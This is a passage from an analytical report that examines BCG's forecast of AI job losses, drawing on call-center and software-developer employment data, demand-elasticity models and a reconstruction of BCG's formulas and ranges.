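By the same formula, a company that cut 40% of its agents would need each remaining agent to resolve 67% more issues. The 2023 assistant delivered less than a quarter of that increase. BCG's forecast for call centers therefore depends on AI handling a large share of conversations by itself.

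BCG may also undercount vulnerable jobs in the rebalanced segment, where AI augments workers and demand is bounded. This segment holds 14% of US jobs, and BCG counts none of them as vulnerable because it expects people to spend the time they save on more complex work. If AI instead raised output per worker by 15% and employers wanted no more output than before, they could do without 13% of those jobs, which is about 3 million, or 1.8% of all US jobs.

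Employers often want more output, though. In November 2026 Anthropic published interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Among the uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased output and 19% cut costs, according to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article about the interviews on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. A marketing team can use spare time to run another campaign, but a call center has fewer options because its workload depends on how many customers need help.

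### What employers have done so far

By late 2026, AI had not led most companies to cut support staff. The research firm Gartner surveyed 275 customer service leaders, and 21% said their organization had made such cuts (Gibson, 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). Those organizations had cut an average of 16.7% of their agents over 18 months. If they were about as large as the others, the cuts removed about 3.5% of all agents in the surveyed organizations (21% × 16.7%).

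That figure probably understates the effect, because employers can also shrink a team without layoffs. In the same survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving agents to other parts of the business, compared with 20% who used forced reductions. If a fifth of a team leaves every year, a hiring freeze shrinks it by a fifth in the first year.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which is based on interviews, also described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Two thirds of the companies had hired fewer people because of AI, 虎嗅网 reported, and only two had eliminated positions and laid people off. Nine had cut back on outsourced work, including customer service. The companies are all Anthropic customers, so they may be further along than most in adopting AI. Surveys of this kind miss layoffs at contractors. When a bank ends its contract with an outside call center, the bank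 has laid off nobody, and no one interviews the call center whose workers lose their jobs.

Leading firms were laying off thousands of support workers as they expanded their use of AI, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Lenta.ru's *Половине сотрудников кол-центров предрекли потерю работы из-за ИИ* (2026). Moneycontrol (2026), an Indian business site, named Microsoft and Uber among the companies that Bloomberg described as using more AI in customer service. Layoff announcements are weak evidence that AI caused the cuts, since a company that wants to save money anyway may prefer to credit AI.

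Other companies cut staff too early. In Gartner's survey, 7% of leaders said they had rehired people after earlier cuts, and another 11% planned to within 18 months. If all of the 7% had made their cuts because of AI, about a third of the organizations that made such cuts have already reversed at least some of them. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, told Gibson that companies end up rehiring when they cut staff based on what they expect from AI, before it has shown it can handle the work. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027.

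Rehiring is a reason to doubt that call center work divides as cleanly as BCG suggested, though it does not refute BCG's conclusion, which concerns what AI can do once companies have reorganized around it. BCG noted that contact center tools are among the most mature uses of AI but are still used in only a limited part of the industry.

### Employment of customer service representatives

The US had 2,666,000 customer service representatives in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. This is the Bureau's latest count, and it predates BCG's report. The occupation is also broader than BCG's call center example, since representatives work in nearly every industry.

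The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that employment in this occupation will fall to 2,524,100 by 2035, a loss of 141,800 jobs, or 5.3%. Only cashiers and general office clerks are projected to lose more jobs. The percentage decline is small for office work, compared with 25.5% for data entry keyers and 34.4% for word processors and typists.

The Bureau had previously projected 2,673,300 representatives in 2034, about 5% fewer than in 2024, according to Lewis in *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*. The 2025 count is already slightly below that, and the Bureau then projected another 5% decline from that lower count.

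Lewis, writing for a company that sells voice AI, reported an even steeper drop. He cited CMP Research's count of 2,595,750 frontline workers in 2025, down more than 218,000 in a year. That implies about 2.81 million in 2024, as does the Bureau's old projection. CMP may therefore have taken its 2024 figure from the Bureau and its 2025 figure from a different series, which would exaggerate the fall. The Bureau's figures suggest a loss of roughly 150,000 jobs, or 5%, and even that could partly reflect changes in how it counts them.

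A fall in US jobs could also come from companies moving the work abroad. Rogelberg reported in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call center employment was still growing fast, and quoted Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, as saying AI was "fueling its expansion". The Philippines' outsourcing sector was also still growing in August, according to Sellers (2026) in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. A tool that improves foreign agents' English, like the one in *Generative AI at Work*, could plausibly help move jobs out of the US without replacing any workers.

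Global figures help here, because moving a job from Ohio to Manila does not change the world total. Revelio Labs, which supplied BCG's headcounts, estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after not falling in any of the previous 62. This suggests that offshoring is not the whole explanation, but it conflicts with Slok's account of an industry expanding overseas. Revelio's data also rely on online profiles, which many call center workers may not have.

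Forecasts for the occupation vary far more than the counts do. Lenta.ru reports that Forrester, another research firm, predicted that half of call center workers could lose their jobs to AI by 2030.

| Source | Who it covers | Change | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, successive counts | US representatives | About −5% | 2024 to 2025 |
| Revelio Labs | Call center workers worldwide | −5.3% | Since December 2023 |
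| Gartner survey, cuts because of AI | Agents at surveyed organizations | About −3.5% | 18 months |
| Bureau projection | US representatives | −5.3% | 2025 to 2035 |
| Forrester forecast | Call center workers | Up to −50% | By 2030 |
| BCG's formula | US call center representatives | More than −40% | 2031 or later |

An occupation has to shrink by almost 10% a year to lose 40% of its jobs in five years, or by 5% a year to lose them in ten. The recent US decline would match the slower schedule if it continued and if AI caused all of it, and neither is certain. The employment figures support BCG on the direction of change, but not yet on a loss as large as its formula implies. However, almost all of them come from a period when companies had weaker AI than they do now.

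The losses also seem to fall mainly on newcomers. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at a Stanford institute, cites payroll data showing that the number of young representatives has fallen since late 2022, while the number of older ones has held steady or risen. Newcomers gained the most from the assistant in *Generative AI at Work*, so AI can evidently help workers do their jobs without ensuring that employers hire them.

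### What usage logs add

AI companies can see whether people hand over whole tasks or work through them with the AI, which looks like a direct test of whether AI replaces or assists workers. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has the fullest published records. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic classed a conversation as automated if the user gave Claude a task with little or no further input. This includes simple instructions, such as translating a document, and repeated small corrections, such as asking for an email and then for a more casual version.

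Usage data show no clear shift toward either automated or collaborative use of AI. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that collaborative use rose slightly in February 2026, both in Claude's chat product and among businesses that build Claude into their own software. But the June edition describes rapid growth in Claude Code and Cowork, products that can work for long stretches without a person, and its main text gives no overall split between automated and collaborative use.

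Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than sessions in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the work within the same kind of task. Producing a blog post, for example, typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

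This is a difficulty for BCG's method, which puts each role in a single category based on the nature of its work. People delegate blog posts to AI in one product and collaborate with it on them in the other, though the posts need about as much judgment in both. Whether AI replaces or assists a worker is also partly the employer's choice. A call center, for example, can buy software that suggests replies to agents or software that answers customers directly.

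The logs can't show what happens to jobs, because a conversation rarely shows who would otherwise have done the work or what the person did with the time saved. Someone who delegates all her reports to Claude may keep her job and take on more clients, while a team that collaborates with it on every reply may shrink by 13%. In work linked to better-paid occupations, users took 1.53 times as many turns per conversation as in work linked to the lowest-paid, and Claude also wrote more per turn. Anthropic thought this looked more like augmentation than displacement, but even if that is true of the conversations, the number of people employed could still fall.

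Logs from chat products also leave out the workers AI has replaced, who matter most to this question. A customer service representative who lost her job to an automated phone line no longer appears in the logs as a worker, and the phone line may run on another company's model. Anthropic expects AI's economic effects to show up in employment and productivity data as much as in its usage logs.

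## Estimating whether cheaper work brings more demand

When AI takes over part of a role, the product usually becomes cheaper to make. If the company lowers its price and customers buy more, it needs people for the extra work AI can't do, and some or all of the jobs survive. In its third step, BCG estimated how likely this is for each role above the 40% line.

BCG calls this step demand expandability. It changes the number of vulnerable jobs only where AI replaces workers, because there it separates divergent roles from substituted ones.

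### What BCG measured

Emerson and colleagues used three kinds of evidence:

- They estimated how strongly output responds to price in each industry. To do this, they compared changes in the industry's price index with changes in its real output (output with inflation taken out), adjusted for growth in the whole economy. The data came from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.
- They looked at job openings in a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey. Restaurants always have many openings because their staff leave so often, so BCG adjusted for normal turnover. If openings stay high even then, BCG takes it as a sign that employers have more work than workers.
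- They considered what might stop an industry from expanding, such as expensive equipment, licenses or long training. An airline can't carry many more passengers without more planes, however cheap its tickets become.

BCG published none of the elasticities or opening rates. Nor did it explain how it combined the three kinds of evidence when they disagreed.

### How cheaper products can create jobs

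The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, derived its effect on employment from a simple model in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019). He assumed that competition forces companies to charge only what the labor costs, so the price equals the wage divided by output per worker.

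Let *g* be the new output per worker divided by the old, so a 50% gain means *g* = 1.5. The price then falls to 1/*g* of what it was. If the elasticity is *e*, customers buy *g*^*e* times as much. Each worker now makes *g* times as much, so employment changes by a factor of *g*^*e* ÷ *g*, or *g*^(*e* − 1).

With a 50% gain in output per worker, the results are:

| Elasticity | Price | Quantity sold | Employment |
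| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −33% | No change | −33% |
| 0.5 | −33% | +22% | −18% |
| 1 | −33% | +50% | No change |
| 1.5 | −33% | +84% | +22% |

Employment grows if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Bessen pointed out that faster technical progress creates jobs faster when demand is elastic enough, though people often assume it destroys more jobs.

BCG called this the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. More efficient engines increase total coal use only if demand for the work they do grows enough as that work gets cheaper. Making workers more productive increases employment only under the same condition.

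The formula also shows a problem with BCG's category of bounded demand, which covers two different situations. Call centers receive a roughly fixed number of calls, so their elasticity is close to 0 and higher productivity cuts jobs. But BCG considers content marketing bounded because companies have limited marketing budgets. If a company spends a fixed sum on content and the price falls by a third, it gets 50% more content. That is an elasticity of exactly 1, so employment stays the same.

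This supports BCG's view that headcount in rebalanced roles may hold steady, as long as companies keep spending the money on marketers rather than on AI software. But if BCG also classed some substituted roles as bounded because of fixed budgets, it probably overstated their job losses.

Bessen's model makes strong assumptions: companies pass on all their savings, labor is their only cost, and wages and customers' incomes stay the same. The formula also assumes that elasticity stays constant as the price falls. It leaves out new or better products, which can raise demand without a price cut.

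For extra demand to create jobs in a role, people must also still do part of the work. Bessen found that full automation had been rare. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But he wrote this before modern AI and expected AI to replace many more occupations eventually.

### Textiles, steel and cars

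In 1958, US makers of broadwoven textiles employed more than 300,000 production workers, and the primary steel industry employed more than 500,000. By 2011, those numbers had fallen to 16,000 and 100,000. Bessen attributed some of the losses to trade but most to technology and changing demand.

Yet both industries, like carmaking, had added workers for decades while their productivity rose quickly. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If imports and working hours had stayed the same, meeting that demand would have required more than three times as many workers.

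Bessen's explanation is that demand became less elastic. He fitted a model of demand to the history of each industry and got these rough estimates:

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

When cloth was expensive, people bought it only for the uses they valued most, such as a first set of clothes. As it became cheaper, they could afford more clothes, then curtains. Eventually they had nearly all the cloth they wanted, so further price cuts barely increased sales. Productivity kept rising, so the mills needed fewer workers.

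The model matches employment in the three industries well over long periods, but it leaves out business cycles, substitutes and new products. Employment fell below the model's estimates in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982, when imports took a large share of those markets.

This history gives reason for caution about BCG's method, which estimates elasticity from past price changes. Such an estimate may work for a 3% price cut but not for a 33% cut, after which customers may already have most of what they want. Bessen expected elasticities to change little over ten or twenty years, which would cover BCG's whole forecast. In his model, however, elasticity depends on prices relative to incomes, not on time. If AI cuts prices much faster than earlier technology did, demand could also be satisfied much sooner.

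### Problems with BCG's measures

BCG's data on prices and output may not reveal elasticity. If a new machine makes furniture cheaper and people buy more of it, the change shows how customers respond to price. But if a housing boom makes more people want furniture, price and output rise together, and a simple comparison would suggest that people buy more when prices go up. Economists usually address this by looking for something that affects only supply, such as a frost that ruins a crop. BCG did not report doing so. Its adjustment for growth in the whole economy removes the effect of general booms, but not of a boom in a single industry.

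BCG's cutoff is also unclear. It classed industries as more elastic if their output was "especially responsive to price movements", which sounds like a comparison with other industries. But whether higher productivity adds or cuts jobs depends on whether elasticity is above or below 1. An industry with an elasticity of 0.7 might rank high and still lose jobs when productivity rises.

An even bigger problem is that BCG measured elasticity for industries but applied it to roles. Suppose sales agents' pay makes up 10% of the price of an insurance policy, and AI lets each agent sell 50% more policies. The cost of selling each policy falls by a third, but the policy gets only 3.3% cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy about 5% more policies, and the insurer needs 30% fewer agents. Bessen's formula would have predicted 22% more agents, because it treats their pay as the entire price.

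In BCG's favor, AI could also cut insurers' other costs, such as handling claims, and agents would benefit if prices fell as a result. BCG also argued that AI would let insurers reach underinsured small businesses and families, which could create work for agents even if prices barely moved. But neither effect follows from the elasticity of the insurance industry.

Employment in an industry can grow while employment in one of its roles does not, as happened with bank tellers. Crane and Soto (2026) explain in *AI and Coder Employment* that cash machines took over much of the tellers' work but also made branches cheaper to run, and changes in regulation encouraged banks to open more of them. The number of tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980, but it would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of banking jobs.

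Many roles also exist in several industries. Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve Board found that about a third of US coders work in computer systems design, while just over half work in industries where coders make up less than a tenth of workers. BCG did not say which industry's elasticity it used for these roles.

Job openings have similar problems. The government survey reports them by industry, not by occupation, and they rise and fall with the economy. Software postings on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, according to Crane and Soto, as interest rates rose and technology companies stopped growing at their pandemic pace. Companies' need for software surely did not fall by half. BCG looked for "persistently" high openings, which would help if it averaged over enough years, but it did not say how many years it used.

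New York Fed economists Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026) also found that the general slowdown matters more than AI so far. In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, they concluded that hiring had slowed overall since late 2022 but saw little sign in job postings of a separate decline caused by AI.

BCG's barriers to expansion can also conflict with its measure of openings. Strict licensing keeps people out of a profession, which leaves employers with more openings they can't fill. BCG would treat those openings as a sign that demand can expand, even though it counts the licensing as a barrier to expansion. Lawyers need a license and years of training, yet BCG classed many of them as amplified, so it must have judged that unmet demand outweighed the barrier.

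A barrier to training new workers doesn't necessarily put existing workers at risk. If demand for legal advice rises and nobody can train new lawyers quickly, the current ones will probably be busier and better paid.

### Why BCG classed software engineers as amplified

Software engineering is the best test of BCG's reasoning on demand, because AI is very good at much of the work and there is plenty of data on software engineers. BCG thought companies still needed people to handle system design and architecture, check AI's code for security and efficiency, and make complex systems work together.

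BCG had no doubt that demand for software could expand. It called the number of companies' software plans "nearly infinite" and expected introducing AI to create more engineering work. As evidence, it cited the growth in the number of software engineers since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

BCG would move software engineers to the divergent segment if AI agents could also do the design, checking and integration. It would then expect "a smaller population of senior, deeply knowledgeable engineering leaders" to produce much more software. BCG said nobody could yet know whether newer models would be able to do this work, and it expected considerable churn in the role in the meantime. The change would raise BCG's count of vulnerable jobs, which currently includes no software engineers.

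Demand can grow in both segments, so proof that the world wants more software doesn't show which segment is the right one. It is more useful to know whether companies still need more engineers to produce that software.

### Developer employment since ChatGPT

The number of US software developers has kept growing. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, counted a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, found that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher.

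Bessen also estimated that output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year between 2003 and 2022. Software output grew faster, by about 9.3% a year, and he concluded that demand was elastic enough to create jobs. But he calculated productivity by dividing software output by the number of developers, so output grows faster than productivity whenever the number of developers rises, whatever caused the rise. His figures can't separate the effect of cheaper software from that of, say, a boom in online business.

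The long-term record supports Bessen better. Output per developer rose by 150% from 2003 to 2025, and the number of developers still grew. Bessen found it hard to see why another 50% increase would reduce the number of jobs. He said it could happen if companies ran out of useful software to build, much as households ran out of uses for cloth, or if AI produced software without people.

Crane and Soto's findings were less encouraging. They studied a broader group of about 5.7 million coders, including programmers, web developers, database administrators and some scientists. Employment in this group grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1% a year since.

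Some of that slowdown could come from trouble in the industries that employ coders. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coders had kept the same share of each industry's workforce as it grew or shrank. Compared with that number, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release. By their rough calculation, there would otherwise be about 500,000 more coding jobs. They warned that this doesn't mean 500,000 people are out of work, since many would have found other jobs.

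The two studies are consistent if the mix of coding jobs is changing. Growth of 1% a year adds about 190,000 coders over the period in which Bessen found 400,000 more developers, so the other coding occupations probably shrank. Bessen noted that the "computer programmer" occupation has been declining for decades. Some of the growth in developers may therefore come from changed job titles, although the two studies also adjusted their data differently.

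It isn't certain that AI caused the slowdown. The gap didn't clearly widen until mid-2024, which fits the gradual adoption of AI, but a statistical test put the break at June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A 2022 tax change also made software development more expensive for companies. When Crane and Soto made their group of coders 25% larger or smaller, most estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

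The slowdown is also larger than productivity alone can easily explain. According to Bessen, annual productivity growth rose by 2.1 percentage points. Even if customers had bought no extra software as a result, this increase could have lowered employment growth by only about 2.1 points, less than the 3 points Crane and Soto found. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different groups, but it suggests that other causes played a part, or that companies slowed hiring because they expected AI to improve. Crane and Soto also raised the second possibility.

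Their method could miss evidence in BCG's favor. If cheaper code creates jobs by making the software industry grow, as happened with the bank tellers, those jobs raise the benchmark and don't count as a benefit of AI. But employment at software companies, which grew by 8.8% a year before the pandemic, has been almost flat since ChatGPT's release.

BCG also expected that introducing AI would create engineering work. Crane and Soto estimated that AI laboratories, startups and AI groups at large technology companies employed less than 2% of US coders in early 2026. That estimate doesn't cover engineers who install AI at ordinary companies, and BCG considered such installation a major source of new work.

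### Job openings and hiring in 2026

Job postings for developers recovered in 2025 and early 2026. In July 2026, Guillermo Gallacher of Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab, reported that US software postings had risen by almost 15% since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code. Total postings fell by 7% in the same period. Postings in other occupations highly exposed to AI also recovered more than average in the year to May 2026, after falling the most since 2022.

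Gallacher thought the timing was too striking to ignore but stressed that correlation isn't causation. The recovery also started from a very low level, and software postings were still 27.5% lower than before the pandemic.

Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software job postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, and some of these were also senior roles. Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) describes a difficult market for new graduates. This pattern resembles what BCG calls a divergent role, in which junior positions disappear first and senior ones remain.

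By November, the recovery had stalled at technology companies. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) used data on more than 9,000 such companies worldwide. Their openings for engineers grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% over the most recent year, and were lower in November than in March.

According to Rachitsky, US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the twelve months to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired at the peak in 2022. Since January 2024, openings have risen by 44% while hiring has fallen by 17%. Rachitsky took this to mean that good engineers are getting harder to find, but companies may also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill. Either way, a rise in openings doesn't guarantee a rise in employment, which is another reason to be wary of BCG's measure.

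Hiring can fall while employment rises if fewer engineers leave. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that companies have little reason to fire engineers who know how their systems work, because they can shrink a team within a few years by not replacing those who quit. If so, total employment will lag behind a fall in demand, and the drop in hiring could be an early sign of one.

BCG also said that pay might rise in amplified roles as companies compete for skilled people. There is little sign of that so far. Advertised pay for software jobs was 2.1% higher in December 2025 than a year earlier, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), and Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages after 2022.

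### Amplified or divergent?

The AI laboratories are probably the furthest along in automating code. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, though useful work may have grown by less, since more code isn't always better code. Writing code by hand has nearly disappeared from the job at this leading company, and engineers increasingly direct the AI and review what it produces.

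By BCG's rules, "amplified" is still the better label for software engineers in late 2026. The number of developers was at a record high in February, and companies still rely on engineers to decide what to build and to check the result. METR also found that AI remains weaker on tasks that need judgment than on coding tasks with checkable answers.

It is a close call, though, and closer than when BCG published its report. Hiring has fallen every year since 2022, openings at technology companies have stopped growing, and the new demand is mostly for senior people. The employment figures also end in early 2026, and the models have kept improving quickly since then. If the number of developers starts to fall while software output keeps rising, BCG should move the role to divergent.

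## Adding up the jobs

By this stage BCG has three results for every role above the 40% line: how much of the work AI can do, whether AI replaces or assists the worker, and whether demand can expand. BCG converts these results into numbers of jobs using two formulas, which it gave only in words.

### The two formulas

Let *J* be the number of jobs in a role, *a* its automation potential, and *d* its demand adjustment, which BCG sets between 0.5 and 1. The number of vulnerable jobs, *V*, is:

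*V* = Σ(*J* × *a*) over substituted roles + Σ(*J* × *a* × *d*) over divergent roles

The sign Σ means adding up the results for all the roles in a segment. The number of reshaped jobs, *R*, is:

*R* = all amplified, rebalanced and enabled jobs + (all substituted and divergent jobs − *V*)

For example, three hypothetical roles might each have 100,000 jobs and an automation potential of 60%. If the first is substituted, 60,000 of its jobs are vulnerable and 40,000 are reshaped. If the second is divergent, between 30,000 and 60,000 are vulnerable, depending on the adjustment, and the rest are reshaped. If the third is amplified, none are vulnerable and all 100,000 are reshaped.

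BCG's formula multiplies the losses by the adjustment, so 1.0 means that extra demand saves no jobs and 0.5 means that it saves half of those at risk. BCG's description is confusing because it says the adjustment reflects "how much employment persists as output grows", which sounds as if 1.0 means that every job survives.

### Reconstructing the totals

BCG did not publish the figures for each role, but its segment shares allow an approximate reconstruction. The one missing number is the average automation potential of substituted and divergent roles. Suppose it is 60%. Each of the two segments holds 12% of US jobs, so:

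- With an adjustment of 0.5, *V* = 0.6 × 12% + 0.6 × 12% × 0.5 = 10.8%.
- With an adjustment of 1.0, *V* = 0.6 × 12% + 0.6 × 12% = 14.4%.

The amplified, rebalanced, enabled, divergent and substituted segments make up 66% of jobs (5% + 14% + 23% + 12% + 12%). Subtracting the vulnerable jobs, which are 10.8% to 14.4% of all jobs, leaves 51.6% to 55.2% reshaped. After rounding, both results fit BCG's published ranges of 10% to 15% vulnerable and 50% to 55% reshaped.

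The 60% is an assumption, but BCG's other numbers limit how far off it can be. All US occupations average 40%, enabled roles score between 25% and 40%, and limited-exposure roles score below 25%. If the 40% average weights each role by its number of jobs, the roles scoring above 40% must average between 52% and 80%. Their average is 66% if the enabled and limited-exposure roles sit at the middle of their bands. That would make 11.9% to 15.8% of jobs vulnerable, so 60% is plausible and possibly a little low.

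The reconstruction also shows that the two headline figures, for vulnerable and reshaped jobs, always add up to 66%, the share of jobs outside the limited-exposure segment. BCG's decisions about substitution and demand determine how that 66% is divided between the two groups. BCG's April newsletter comes close to making this clear by listing the third of jobs that AI will leave largely unchanged right after the other two figures. A reader who finds the 10% to 15% convincing therefore has no separate reason to believe the 50% to 55%. More than two fifths of the latter figure comes from the enabled roles, and so depends on BCG's choice of 25% as the cutoff.

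In the model, BCG's sorting of roles also guaranteed the conclusion in its title, *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces*. Jobs can be lost in only two segments, which hold 24% of all jobs. Even if AI could do all the work in those roles and demand did not grow, 24% of jobs would be vulnerable, still fewer than the 42% that would be reshaped.

### How much each choice changes the result

The table changes one assumption of the reconstruction at a time, except in the last row, which changes two. Each range runs from one end of the demand adjustment to the other.

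| Assumption | Vulnerable | Reshaped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction with an average potential of 60% | 10.8% to 14.4% | 51.6% to 55.2% |
| Average potential of 50% | 9.0% to 12.0% | 54.0% to 57.0% |
| Average potential of 70% | 12.6% to 16.8% | 49.2% to 53.4% |
| Demand can save every job at risk in divergent roles | 7.2% to 14.4% | 51.6% to 58.8% |
| Enabled roles don't count as reshaped | 10.8% to 14.4% | 28.6% to 32.2% |
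| Lower cutoff at 30% instead of 25% | 10.8% to 14.4% | 43.9% to 47.5% |
| Enabled roles lose jobs as substituted roles do | 18.3% to 21.9% | 44.1% to 47.7% |
| Amplified roles become divergent | 12.3% to 17.4% | 48.6% to 53.7% |
| Amplified roles become divergent and rebalanced roles become substituted | 20.7% to 25.8% | 40.2% to 45.3% |

(The row with the 30% cutoff assumes that enabled jobs are spread evenly between 25% and 40%. The row in which enabled roles lose jobs gives them an average potential of 32.5%.)

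The enabled roles make the biggest difference to the reshaped figure, though BCG expects AI to leave the structure of their work fundamentally unchanged. Excluding them, and using BCG's rounded range for vulnerable jobs, lowers the share of reshaped jobs to between 28% and 33%. That range is the better one to use if "reshaped" means that an employer has reorganized the job.

The estimate of vulnerable jobs depends most on how BCG classifies the rebalanced roles, such as content marketing and academic research. BCG expects AI to assist people in these roles, whose budgets are limited. If AI replaced them instead, another 8.4% of US jobs, or about 14 million, would become vulnerable. Reclassifying software engineers and the other amplified roles, which BCG said could happen if AI agents improved enough, would add only 1.5 to 3 percentage points. The public argument about whether AI will replace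 programmers therefore concerns a fairly small part of the total, while the classification of rebalanced roles gets much less attention and has about three to six times the effect.

All these additions assume that the reclassified roles also have an average potential of 60%. Roles in which BCG expects AI to assist people probably score lower, because their work involves more judgment. If the rebalanced roles averaged 50%, moving them would add 7 points instead of 8.4.

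The 40% line creates a sudden jump. A role with 100,000 jobs adds nothing to the vulnerable total if its automation potential is 39%, but adds 41,000 if its potential is 41% and BCG judges it substituted. It is hard to believe that AI could do 39% of a role's work without eliminating any jobs, but would eliminate 41,000 after a slight improvement. BCG explained that companies are less likely to prioritize roles below the line in the next four to five years. That could justify a lower rate of job loss for those roles, but the formula uses a rate of zero for all enabled roles, which hold 23% of jobs.

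### What the ranges mean

BCG gave no confidence level, such as 95%, for its ranges and did not explain how it arrived at them. They are not confidence intervals, which show how far an estimate might be off because researchers observed only a sample. In the reconstruction, the demand adjustment alone produces almost the whole range from 10% to 15%. If BCG calculated the range that way, it treated the task scores, the judgments about substitution and the headcounts as exact.

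The task scores are far from exact. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yin and colleagues had three newer AI models apply the rating instructions from *GPTs are GPTs*. The highest of the three average exposure scores was 3.6 times the lowest. BCG used different instructions, so its error could be much smaller. But its published endpoints fit the reconstruction only if the average potential is between about 56% and 63%, and BCG disclosed nothing that supports that much precision.

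### Gross losses and new jobs

BCG's 10% to 15% is mostly a count of gross job losses, without subtracting the jobs created. If 20 million jobs disappeared and employers created 25 million others, total employment would rise by 5 million and BCG's estimate would still be right. Ramírez and colleagues at McKinsey also count the jobs created, so their result measures something different from BCG's.

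BCG's demand adjustment subtracts some of the losses in divergent roles, so its figure isn't purely gross, but the figure leaves out all other job gains. BCG wrote that employment in amplified roles may grow, but its formula adds no jobs there. The figure also excludes the engineers and project managers whom companies hire to install AI, though BCG named them as an example of new work and said there were too few of them.

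Growth in amplified roles alone could not make up for the losses. These roles make up 5% of jobs, so they would have to more than triple to replace even the 10.8% of jobs lost at the bottom of the reconstructed range. Most of the replacement jobs would have to come from other existing roles or from new occupations.

The demand adjustment also implies less growth in output than the name "expandable demand" suggests. If AI does 60% of the work, each unit of output needs only 40% as much human labor, so output must grow to 2.5 times its old size to keep employment level (0.4 × 2.5 = 1). BCG's lowest adjustment, 0.5, leaves 70% of the jobs, which implies that output grows to only 1.75 times its old size (0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7).

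In Bessen's model, this outcome requires an elasticity of about 0.6 if prices fall as far as labor use does. That is well below the 1 needed to keep employment level, so BCG's best case for a divergent role still assumes fairly weak demand. The formula also cannot represent a role in which AI increases employment. If demand for insurance advice or IT support, another of BCG's divergent examples, turned out to be elastic, BCG would have overstated the losses there.

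### Does automating 60% of the work remove 60% of the jobs?

If AI can do 60% of the work in a substituted role, the formula counts 60% of those jobs as vulnerable. Emerson and colleagues wrote that they did not equate "automatable tasks with job loss", but that is true only of amplified and rebalanced roles.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. BCG's formula would instead count nine in ten of those jobs as vulnerable if the role were substituted. The economist Joshua Gans discusses Amodei's remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent* and considers both outcomes possible. Lawyers freed from reviewing documents might spend more time on strategy and attract more clients, or there might be less work for lawyers.

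BCG's multiplication is exactly right under some strict conditions. If 1,000 clerks spend 60% of their time on steps that AI can do, the remaining work is enough to keep 400 of them busy full time. The employer can cut the other 600 if customers want no more output than before, the clerks can take over one another's remaining tasks, those tasks take no longer than they used to, and nobody has to check the AI. A large processing center might come close to meeting these conditions. A dental practice with one receptionist can't cut her job, because no other receptionist can take over her remaining tasks.

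In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model the condition about separating tasks. In a weak bundle, an employer can give one task to AI and leave the rest to a person with little loss. AI then narrows the job and, if demand is inelastic enough, reduces the need for workers. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be separated, so AI improves the person's work without replacing them. BCG's formula for substituted roles describes a weak bundle with fixed demand. That fits a call center reasonably well, if BCG is right that AI can take the routine calls and leave the exceptions to people. It is much less clear that it fits financial analysts, some of whom BCG also put in the substituted segment, because an analyst who no longer builds a financial model may find it harder to judge the result.

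#### Where the automatable tasks are

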